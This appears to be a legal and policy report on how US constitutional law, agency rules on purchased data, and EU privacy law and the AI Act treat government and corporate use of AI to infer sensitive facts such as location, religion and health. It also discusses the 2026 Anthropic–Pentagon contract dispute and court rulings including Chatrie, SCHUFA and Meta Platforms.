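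Kagan's opinion describes Location History as more intrusive than the phone-mast records in *Carpenter*. Location History logged a position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 for the mast records, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. It let police reconstruct anyone's past movements without having suspected them beforehand. Users also consulted and edited it like a diary, whereas few people know that mast records exist.

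The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little and that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show the reason for the visit. The Court replied that people consider some trips private no matter how short, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that a geofence lets police start from such a place and see who visits.

It also rejected the idea that a search begins only once the government has learned enough. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. A search does not become lawful or unlawful because of what it finds. The government had conceded that tracking someone into a private home would probably be a search, but officers who request two hours of records cannot know in advance where the phone went. The officers in this case had also picked those two hours in hindsight from a log of everything.

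A time limit would also have been hard to apply. Kagan asked whether, if six hours of records were unprotected, an officer could request the morning's records, wait half an hour and then request the afternoon's. Under the mosaic theory, courts have to decide how much data triggers protection. The ruling removes that problem for phone location, because even a brief stretch of records is now protected.

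As in *Carpenter*, the third-party doctrine did not apply because location data is far more revealing than the records in *Miller* and *Smith*, and users do not truly share it. The government pointed out that Location History was optional and that only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. The Court answered that Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not explain how often or how precisely it would track them. People also choose to use email and photo services, so removing protection from everything optional would leave little on a phone protected.

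The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether the evidence can be used even if it was not. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects Chatrie to lose on the second question, and adds that nobody yet knows whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants, but many other apps still collect location data.

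### The separate opinions

Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have gone further and held that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers decided without a magistrate whose movements and names to obtain.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought the Court should not have taken the case, since the good-faith rule made Chatrie's conviction almost certain to stand and Google had already abandoned the system. On the merits, he considered the data no different from the bank records in *Miller*, because Chatrie had chosen to give it to a company that used it for its own business. He also distinguished *Carpenter* because the police obtained two hours of data instead of a week or more, and centred the circle on a public place. The majority noted that the circle included a church, and that the data from the second step tracked people to private homes, a school and a hospital.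 Justice Barrett joined this part of Alito's reasoning and wrote separately to say that she did not object to *Carpenter*.

Alito's strongest objection is that the majority cannot explain why bank records should get less protection. A modern card statement also shows visits to clinics and donations to churches. The majority repeats *Carpenter*'s description of bank and telephone records as "limited types of personal information", which fits cheques from the 1970s better than a list of everything someone buys. Alito predicted that warrants may soon be necessary for Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a neutral brief in the case, likewise concludes in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that the third-party doctrine survives but covers less and less of digital life.

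Gorsuch would drop the expectation-of-privacy test and ask whether the government searched something that belonged to the person. He concluded that Location History was Chatrie's property because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and, under Google's terms, keep others out. Alito replied that even if Chatrie owned the file, nobody owns the facts in it. The police had received a spreadsheet that Google compiled from the file. Alito wrote that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could still ask its proofreader whether he had been at the credit union.

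If Alito is right, property rights offer little protection against inference, because a fact that a model infers was never in any file the person owned. Even on Gorsuch's view, the person would need to own the data that went into the model.

### Is analysing lawfully held data a search?

In *Karo*, *Kyllo*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the search consisted of obtaining information. None of these decisions settles whether the government conducts another search when it analyses data it already lawfully holds.

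Kerr, whose brief the Court cited in *Chatrie* on other points, is the leading advocate of the view that an inference is not a search. He argues that the Fourth Amendment governs how the government gets information, and that examining the information afterwards is ordinary detective work. The footnote in *Kyllo* supports him. The opposite rule would also be hard to apply, because detectives routinely notice new connections when they reread old files, and it is unclear when doing so would require a warrant. Software does this faster, but speed alone doesn't obviously turn reasoning into a search.

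The main authority on the other side concerns foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has allowed the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. When Americans write to these targets, the government collects their messages too, and officials have searched the resulting databases by Americans' names. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) reports that the FBI misused this power to look up people protesting the killing of George Floyd, among others.

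In *United States v. Hasbrajami* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that such a query could be a separate Fourth Amendment event, which must be reasonable even if the collection was lawful. The case went back to a trial judge, who ruled in December 2024 that the queries had required a warrant or a recognised exception. Brookings notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme nationally, has rejected this argument.

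Outside intelligence law, there is some support for the idea that examining data the government already holds can itself be a search. Police who arrest someone may take the person's phone, but since *Riley v. California* (2014) they have generally needed a warrant to look through it, so lawfully holding something doesn't always give them the right to examine it. In his *Chatrie* opinion, Gorsuch counts the officers' examination of the data as a search, in addition to Google's search.

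Even if *Hasbrajami* prevails, it would only partly cover inference. A query retrieves messages that someone wrote, whereas a model run on the same database might conclude that the writer is ill although no message mentions it. A court would have to extend the reasoning to call that conclusion a search. The reasoning also fits best where the government gathered the data without a warrant and then used it against people it could not have targeted. It fits less well when an officer reads public posts, because the officer has not gathered anything private.

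Suppose police want to know where a woman was last Tuesday. If they order a company to hand over her phone location records, *Chatrie* normally requires a warrant. If they instead obtain her card payment records and a model reconstructs her route from the shops, *Miller* still appears to let them have the records, and the Court has agreed that an inference alone is not a search. Her lawyer would have to argue that payment records now reveal so much that obtaining them is itself a search, as *Carpenter* held for phone location records. That argument becomes stronger as models improve, but the Court has not ruled on it.

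Public movements raise a similar problem. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, ask whether the decision reaches licence-plate readers, drones and face recognition at a protest. The Court in *Chatrie* distinguished *Knotts* partly because the car in *Knotts* had stayed on public roads, so the government could argue that the ruling doesn't cover cameras that watch only streets. Laperruque and Ringrose answer that it would be illogical to protect people inside a clinic while letting police track everyone going in and out.

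### Location data that the government buys

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government compelled a company to hand over records. It can also buy similar data from brokers, and the Court has not decided whether a purchase is a search. Kagan's opinion in *Chatrie* could support either answer. It describes the police as intruding when they "demand" location information, which a buyer does not do. But elsewhere it finds a search when police "acquire" or "access" the data, which would include buying it.

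The privacy advocates Laperruque and Ringrose argue that the reasoning in *Chatrie* also covers government purchases of data. They say that someone whose flashlight or prayer app sends her location to a broker has shared it no more willingly than Chatrie did, and that paying the company should make no difference. The counterargument is that the company sells the data freely, and police have never had to ignore what any member of the public can see. The strength of that argument depends on whether data for sale is public in the same sense as a car on a road. *Chatrie* makes that comparison harder to defend, because the Court refused to treat information as exposed to the government merely because a company had it.

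US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that the data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment concern because it comes with an advertising identifier, a code that apps use to recognise a device, instead of a phone number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this argument spurious, since buyers can link the codes to people. The records at the first step in *Chatrie* had no names either, and the Court treated that step as part of the search. A broker's data may be even easier to link to a person, because it can show where a device spends every night.

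Congress could settle the matter by statute. A court can settle it only if someone learns of a purchase and challenges it, and agencies rarely disclose what they buy. Even when the method was known from the start, as in *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court ruled seven years after the police applied for the warrant.

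## What rules bind agencies that buy data and analyse it with AI?

Federal agencies that buy data about Americans mostly follow rules they apply to themselves. The Supreme Court has not decided whether *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* extend to purchases, and no general federal statute requires a warrant to buy data. Intelligence agencies must consider what a dataset could reveal before they buy it, but face few specific limits on what they may then use a model to infer from it.

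### From a phone app to an analyst

A woman who lets a weather app read her location may be sharing it with companies she has never heard of. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main routes by which brokers get such data. In one, a data broker pays the app's developer to include a software development kit, a piece of the broker's code. Once the woman gives the app permission, the kit can send her location to the broker, sometimes even when she isn't using the app.

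The other route is the automated auction for advertising space. In the milliseconds before an advertisement appears, software offers the space to many buyers. The offer may include the phone's advertising identifier, its GPS coordinates and the name of the app. Companies can keep this information even if they lose, so a broker can gather locations just by taking part. In a document that the news site 404 Media obtained, US Customs and Border Protection acknowledged that some of the location data it bought came from such auctions.

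Brokers also buy from one another. Gravy Analytics combined data from suppliers that had bought some of it elsewhere. It sold mainly to businesses, while its subsidiary Venntel became a main supplier to federal agencies. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought phone locations from Venntel and another company, Babel Street. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published spreadsheets that Customs had received from Venntel. They held hundreds of thousands of location points, a small fraction of what the agency could obtain. That year the FBI contracted for thousands of licences to Babel Street's social media search tool. In March 2026 its director, Kash Patel, told senators that the bureau buys commercially available information and has gained valuable intelligence from it.

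The military buys data too, according to press reports collected in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches bought access to a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes included people's browsing history and the contents of their messages. The Defense Department admits to buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

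Agencies were combining such datasets before language models existed, usually by matching a name or phone number that appeared in both. A language model doesn't need such a match, and it also lets an analyst start with a trait and ask who in the data seems to have it. One of Just Security's examples is asking who is likely to join a protest against ICE. Since few people attend any one protest, many of the names would probably be wrong. An analyst who expects more blame for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm may act on them anyway.

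### What counts as collection

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, is the main source of rules for intelligence agencies. Each agency follows procedures, approved by the Attorney General, on when it may collect, keep and share information about "U.S. persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents. To do so, it needs an authorised purpose such as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Just Security argues that agencies can stretch this limit, because the administration has designated foreign groups as terrorist organisations, which gives agencies an opening to investigate Americans with even a thin connection to them.

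The order allows agencies to collect publicly available information about Americans. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines "publicly available" to include information that the public can get "by subscription or purchase". An agency can therefore argue that a data broker's file counts as publicly available.

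The Defense Department applies the order through DoD Manual 5240.01, which defines information as collected once a unit receives it, whether or not the unit keeps it. An older regulation counted electronic data as collected only after someone processed it into intelligible form, so the military could hold raw data without officially having collected it. The ODNI framework also defines collection as receipt, so under both documents the rules apply to a purchased dataset as soon as it arrives.

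An inference does not fit this definition well. Suppose an agency has bought a man's location records and a model concludes from them that he is Muslim. The agency has received nothing new, so it has not collected his religion. The procedures on keeping and sharing information about Americans should still apply to the conclusion, but they mainly require the agency to have a proper purpose for the information. They do not require the fact to be one the agency could lawfully have collected directly.

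### How an agency decides that data is sensitive

The ODNI framework sets further rules for bought data. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the framework to replace a May 2024 version, and guidance from the U.S. Space Force (2026) still applies it. The framework covers only intelligence agencies, so it does not govern purchases by Customs and Border Protection or ICE for ordinary law enforcement.

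Its stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data. To qualify, a dataset must come from a commercial seller, for a fee or as a free offer of something the seller normally charges for. Officials must also know or reasonably expect that it contains at least one of the following:

| Contents | Amount needed |
|---|---|
| Information that identifies Americans | A "substantial volume" |
| Attributes such as religion, health, politics or finances, traceable to particular Americans | More than a minimal volume |
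| Activities that show a pattern of life, reveal affiliations or help to predict future acts | More than a minimal volume |

Inference affects this test in two ways. Data is traceable if someone could link it to a person "by correlating the dataset with other available information", so a dataset with the names removed can still fall under the rules. The last row also covers data that lets an analyst work out what people believe or will do next. A file of phone locations with no column for religion can still be sensitive, because it may show who goes to a mosque every Friday.

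The framework is less clear about data from which only a model could infer a sensitive fact. It covers data that "captures" an attribute or "reveals" an affiliation, but does not specify how much inference that can involve, so each agency chooses its own reading. A broad reading would make almost any large collection of ordinary writing sensitive, since models can infer politics or health from text that mentions neither. A narrow one would exclude much of what models can infer.

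Just Security criticises this discretion and the framework's failure to name location tracking as a sensitive category. The second criticism is slightly unfair, because the framework's definition of identifying information gives a phone's movements "over an extended period of time" as an example. But that example does not clearly cover the short stretches of location history that the Supreme Court protected in *Chatrie*.

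Before an agency obtains sensitive data, it must identify why it needs the data, confirm its legal authority, assess the privacy risks and try to find out where the data came from. It must also consider techniques such as filtering or masking, and conclude that the value of the data probably outweighs the risks it can't reduce. The head of the agency, or a senior delegate, then approves the purchase in writing. In an emergency, the agency can complete the paperwork later.

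Afterwards the agency must evaluate its existing safeguards and, if it needs more, choose "one or more" from a list. Some of these could limit what analysts do with a model. An agency might require a senior official's approval before anyone searches for known Americans or mines the data for patterns, or it could choose extra training instead. No judge reviews the choice, but agencies report each year to ODNI, which is supposed to publish a report every two years.

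The framework partly covers inference, because its definition of processing includes the creation of information. An agency that runs a model on bought data to produce a conclusion about someone is therefore processing that data and must follow the framework's general principles. One principle bars agencies from processing bought data to disadvantage people because of their race, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits, or to punish someone "based solely" on the exercise of constitutional rights. This rule covers a model's conclusions as well as the original records. The word "solely" would make the ban on punishment hard to enforce, because an official could cite any second reason.

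Public posts that an agency gathers for free fall outside the stricter rules, even if a model infers the same facts from them as from a purchased file. Under an exemption for research and development, an agency may obtain sensitive data without the usual steps if it notifies ODNI, puts the work under a review board, and uses the data for nothing else. The exemption does not settle whether an agency breaks the last condition if it trains a model on the data and later uses the model in its operations.

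### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026). The new memorandum forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but it does not define surveillance. If an agency may lawfully buy location data and analyse it, this wording does not stop it from using a model for the analysis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called the memorandum's references to rights lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

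The memorandum also ordered officials to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. No published version was known by early December, though officials could have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum rescinded the Biden-era guidance in June, so agencies lost the old safeguards before the public saw any replacement.

Section 702, which authorised the warrantless collection of foreigners' communications, lapsed on 12 June, a week after the memorandum. The lapse did not affect purchases from brokers, which had never depended on the law, but it put at risk one of the few legal regimes that regulate the analysis of information the government already holds. Agencies had to write procedures for searching the collected messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had to check that these procedures complied with the Fourth Amendment,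 but commercial datasets have no equivalent review.

Collection under Section 702 has not stopped, because the law's transition provisions keep the last annual certifications valid until they expire. The court approved them on 17 March 2026, so they will probably expire on 17 March 2027. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still obey directives the government has already issued, and the court keeps its oversight role. After the certifications expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

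Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November. Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew it before the new Congress sits in January. Senator Ron Wyden opposed any renewal before then without major reforms, and reformers have long sought a warrant requirement. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the extension to the annual defence bill.

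### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute in 2026 showed how much depends on the meaning of "surveillance". US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon demanded in fall 2025 that Anthropic drop its restrictions on Claude's use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

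The Pentagon considered the surveillance restriction unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", Fox News reports in *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

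These positions are compatible if buying and analysing commercial data does not count as mass surveillance, which is how Just Security describes the government's view. Bought data was also what the two sides could not agree on. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown*, citing the New York Times, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, pushed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use its technology on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater* reports that Amodei told staff in a memo that the Pentagon had offered, near the end of the talks, to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about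 the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is one side's account, but if it is right, the Pentagon objected less to a general ban on surveillance than to words that would have covered inference from purchased records.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. That contract named only "private information", which, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out, would have left location, browsing and financial data from brokers unprotected. The two sides amended it on 2 March. As amended, it bars the department from using OpenAI's tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the tools.

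The word "use" makes this clause broader than a ban on purchases, because it also covers running a model on records the department bought years ago. But the clause prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* warns that these qualifiers could greatly weaken it. An analyst who runs a model on a bulk dataset to find foreign agents, and incidentally learns a great deal about Americans, might not be tracking them deliberately.

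Contract terms like these are also hard to enforce. The California court found that Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude or block a forbidden use once the model was deployed. Even if the department had accepted Anthropic's wording, the company would have had to rely on the department to follow it.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

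In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute. On 25 September it upheld that designation, with one judge dissenting, and found the defence secretary had acted within his powers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither required a court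 to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse bought data about Americans.

### The case for buying

The government has reasonable arguments for these purchases. Companies sell the same data to businesses and, as ODNI points out, to foreign adversaries. Banning American agencies from buying it would not protect anyone from the Chinese or Russian intelligence services, and it would leave American analysts with less information than their opponents. The data can also help an agency catch spies or trace a smuggling network when it does not yet know whom to name in a warrant.

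Buying data also differs from demanding it, because the seller can refuse and the data is obtained without a break-in. Intelligence agencies must assess sensitive data, document their reasons and protect what they buy, which is more than most private buyers have to do. ODNI says its framework is meant to keep useful information available while protecting civil liberties.

These arguments work best for data on foreigners or for narrow searches linked to a known threat. They are weaker for files covering millions of Americans, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest people, refuse them entry or put them on watchlists. The seller's consent also doesn't show that the people in the data consented, and many of them don't know about the sale. Foreign governments' access to the data is a reason to restrict the brokers as well as to let American agencies buy it.

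### Two bills in Congress

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would prohibit federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, also bipartisan, would require warrants for purchases as part of a wider overhaul of surveillance law. It was still pending in 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current session ends.

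Both bills would block much of agencies' data buying, but their restrictions on bought data depend on where the data came from. The House-passed text of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act covers records that a third party has collected from or about someone's device or online account. It less clearly covers a broker's own guess, such as a score for how likely someone is to be pregnant, when the broker sells the score without the records behind it.

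The bill would keep courts from admitting unlawfully purchased records or any evidence derived from them, so prosecutors could not get round the ban by presenting a model's conclusions in place of the data. It would not apply if an agency inferred the same fact from public posts or files it lawfully holds.

Restricting data purchases would still limit inference in practice. A model needs information about a person to infer where she worships or which clinic she visits, and a broker's record of her movements is much better evidence than most of what she posts in public.

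## When does European law treat an inference like collected data?

In the European Union, a broker's guess that a woman is pregnant is personal data whether or not it is right. It is almost certainly health data too, which companies generally may not use without her explicit consent or another specific exception. The American bills on data purchases would probably not cover the guess. European law is less effective once a company holds the guess, because several GDPR rights work poorly for conclusions a company has drawn itself.

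### When a guess is personal data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to a person whom someone has identified or could identify. An organisation that stores, analyses or passes on such data needs a legal ground, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. The definition does not depend on whether the information is true or how the organisation obtained it. European privacy regulators concluded in 2007, under an earlier law with the same definition, that opinions and false statements can be personal data.

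It is harder to say when a conclusion "relates to" a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law at the request of national courts, first dealt with this in *YS and Others* (2014). Three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had analysed their case. The Court held that the facts, such as an applicant's nationality and religion, were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. It saw the analysis as information about how the authority had applied the law. It also reasoned that people have a right to see their data so that they can check it and have errors corrected, and that an applicant cannot check a legal analysis for accuracy in this way.

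Three years later, in *Nowak* (2017), the Court took a broader view of personal data. Peter Nowak had failed an Irish accountancy exam and asked for his script. Ireland's data protection regulator rejected his complaint because it did not consider an exam script personal data. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. It said opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. The examiner's comments met this test because they assessed Nowak's knowledge and could affect his career.

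Most of what a model concludes about someone resembles the examiner's comments. A credit score, for example, describes a person, is used to assess her and affects whether she can borrow. A model's reasoning about whether her case meets a legal test is closer to the Dutch analysis, though any facts about her in that reasoning would still be personal data.

The person must also be identifiable. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment to the GDPR, summarises the Court's approach, under which an organisation does not hold identifiable data if identifying the person would be illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labour. The Hacker News experiments showed that language models reduce all three, so old forum posts that nobody could practically trace may become personal data even if their text stays the same.

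### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or the person having "manifestly made public" the data. The special categories include data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. Three rulings have established that the prohibition also applies to data from which someone could infer such a fact.

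The first, *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), came from Lithuania, where the director of a publicly funded environmental body refused to file a declaration of private interests. The law required officials to name their spouse or partner, and the ethics commission published much of each declaration online. No declaration stated anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader could usually work it out from the partner's name. The Court held that publishing the name was processing of special-category data because a reader could discover the orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction".

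*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data from other companies' websites and apps. Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine this data with users' accounts without their consent. Some of the sites were for gay dating, political parties or health, so a visit could point to a user's sexuality, politics or illness. The Court held that collecting and linking the visits falls under Article 9 if it allows such information to be revealed, whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it. The Court also held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9's prohibition.

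In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him for handling the orders, which contained names, delivery addresses and the products chosen, without explicit consent. The Court ruled that this was health data. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer, and if it was for someone else, the order might reveal something about that person's health. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar, had thought it was not health data, because someone who buys a painkiller may be buying it for a relative or to keep in a cupboard. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in 2025 and found for the competitor.

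These rulings protect data before anyone draws an inference from it. A customer's order was already health data if the pharmacist could have concluded from it that the customer was ill, whether or not he did. American constitutional law does almost the opposite, since *Miller* still appears to leave bank records unprotected however much someone could infer from them. The European rulings also protect people when a model's inference about them is wrong, because the Court disregards whether the information is correct.

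The main objection is that the rule has no obvious limit. A surname can suggest ethnic origin, and a supermarket order without pork or alcohol can suggest religion. If every such hint triggers Article 9, a large share of ordinary commerce needs explicit consent, and companies can't tell in advance which data is covered. The Court has not set a minimum probability for an inference to trigger it. But a narrower rule would let a company collect the hints freely and infer the sensitive fact later, which is much easier to hide than asking for it on a form.

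### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

Lenders could once avoid this rule by dividing the work. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA calculates a person's probability of repaying, and a bank decides whether to lend. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency outlined its method but withheld the weights as trade secrets, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

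In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, and no one would have to explain the score to the applicant. The law can therefore regulate an inference as a decision by the company that makes it.

The ruling does not cover scores to which a bank gives only modest weight, or predictions with minor consequences, such as which advertisement to show. Where Article 22 does apply, people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The Court held this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. If the credit agency believed that the explanation would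 expose trade secrets, it had to show them to the regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

### Rights that weaken when the data is inferred

Although inferred data is personal data, not all of the GDPR's rights apply to it equally well:

| Right | How it applies to an inference |
|---|---|
| To be told about the data | Applies, with exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort |
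| To see the data | Applies, but companies may invoke trade secrets |
| To correct it | Hard to use against a prediction or an opinion |
| To object | Applies if the company relies on legitimate interests, but the company can override most objections |
| To move it to another service | Does not apply, since the person did not provide the data |

The first right is stronger than it once seemed. In *Másdi* (2024), a dispute over Hungarian Covid certificates, the Court treated data that an authority had generated itself as data obtained from a source other than the person. The GDPR's notification rules cover such data, so an organisation can't avoid them by arguing that it never collected the fact.

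The right to correction is the weakest of the rights that apply. A woman can prove that her address is wrong, but she can't prove that a predicted 30% chance of falling ill within ten years is wrong, even if she stays healthy. In *Nowak*, the candidate could not use this right to change his wrong exam answers, because the script accurately recorded what he had written. A company could likewise reply that its file accurately records what its model predicted.

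The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. Someone who pastes a neighbour's posts into a chatbot at home to find out whether the neighbour is gay is probably exempt, but the company running the chatbot is not.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, called inferences "economy class" personal data because of such gaps. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to explain why the input data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable. A lender that judged applicants by their Facebook friends would find it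 hardest to explain why that data is an acceptable basis, even if the method predicted defaults well.

The GDPR arguably already requires much of this, since it demands fairness and accuracy, and a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) calls for sound statistical methods in profiling. *SCHUFA* has strengthened that argument since 2019. But Article 22 still doesn't cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, and the general principles don't tell a company what it has to show.

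Companies also worry about disclosing trade secrets, though *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* offers a way to handle this. It is harder to see who should decide which data is an acceptable basis for an inference. Regulators would have to rule on questions that a parliament would normally settle, such as whether an insurer may consider shopping habits.

The reliability of inferences about sensitive traits is also hard to test. To show that its model identifies depression accurately, a company needs to know which people in a test group are depressed. It would therefore have to collect data that Article 9 protects, or rely on volunteers who may not resemble its customers. The problem is much smaller for credit scores, because lenders eventually learn who repaid.

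### Inferences the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, goes further for a few inferences. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some uses of AI outright, so even the consent of the person concerned does not make them lawful. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three of the bans concern inference:

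| Banned inference | Exceptions |
|---|---|
| Using a person's biometric data, such as their face or voice, to infer their race, religion or philosophy, politics, membership of a union, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Systems intended for medical or safety reasons |
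| Predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality | Systems supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity |

The biometric ban would cover a camera system that sorted pedestrians by religion, but not a language model that infers religion from written comments, because ordinary text is not biometric data. The ban's list of traits omits health, age, sex and income, so it would not cover a system that guessed income from a voice, as several models tried to do in the experiment on public lectures. The exception for labelling lets developers sort images by skin colour, for example to check that a training set represents everyone.

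The Commission's 2025 guidelines confine the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions to biometric data, so the ban does not cover software that judges an employee's mood from her emails. An employer may not use voice analysis to detect anger in call-centre staff, but the ban does not stop the employer from using it on customers. Tiredness and pain are physical states under the Act, so a system that warns a lorry driver he is falling asleep does not infer an emotion. The ban has an exception for safety, which the Commission reads as the protection of life and health. That exception does not cover emotion detection to prevent theft.

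The ban on crime prediction covers predictions based solely on a person's profile or characteristics. The Act's recitals give nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Police may use software to help assess whether a person was involved in a crime if they also have a verifiable fact linking the person to it. The ban generally doesn't cover predictions about where burglaries will happen, because they are not about individuals.

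All three rules restrict the use of AI in particular settings, which makes them easier to understand than Article 9 but also easier to avoid. A company can often stay outside Article 5 by analysing text instead of faces, although the GDPR still applies to what it infers. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the kind of intelligence analysis described in the previous section. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved a further prohibition in June 2026, on "nudifier" apps, but it concerns fabricated images, not inferences.

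### Sensitive data left in training sets

Article 9 is a problem for companies that train models on web text, because that text inevitably reveals people's illnesses, beliefs and sexual orientation, and nobody has asked those people for consent. After the *Meta* ruling, a single sensitive item could bring the whole collection under Article 9's prohibition if the developer can't separate it out.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of *OT*. The Commission dropped that change (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*) and instead proposed an exception for developing and operating AI.

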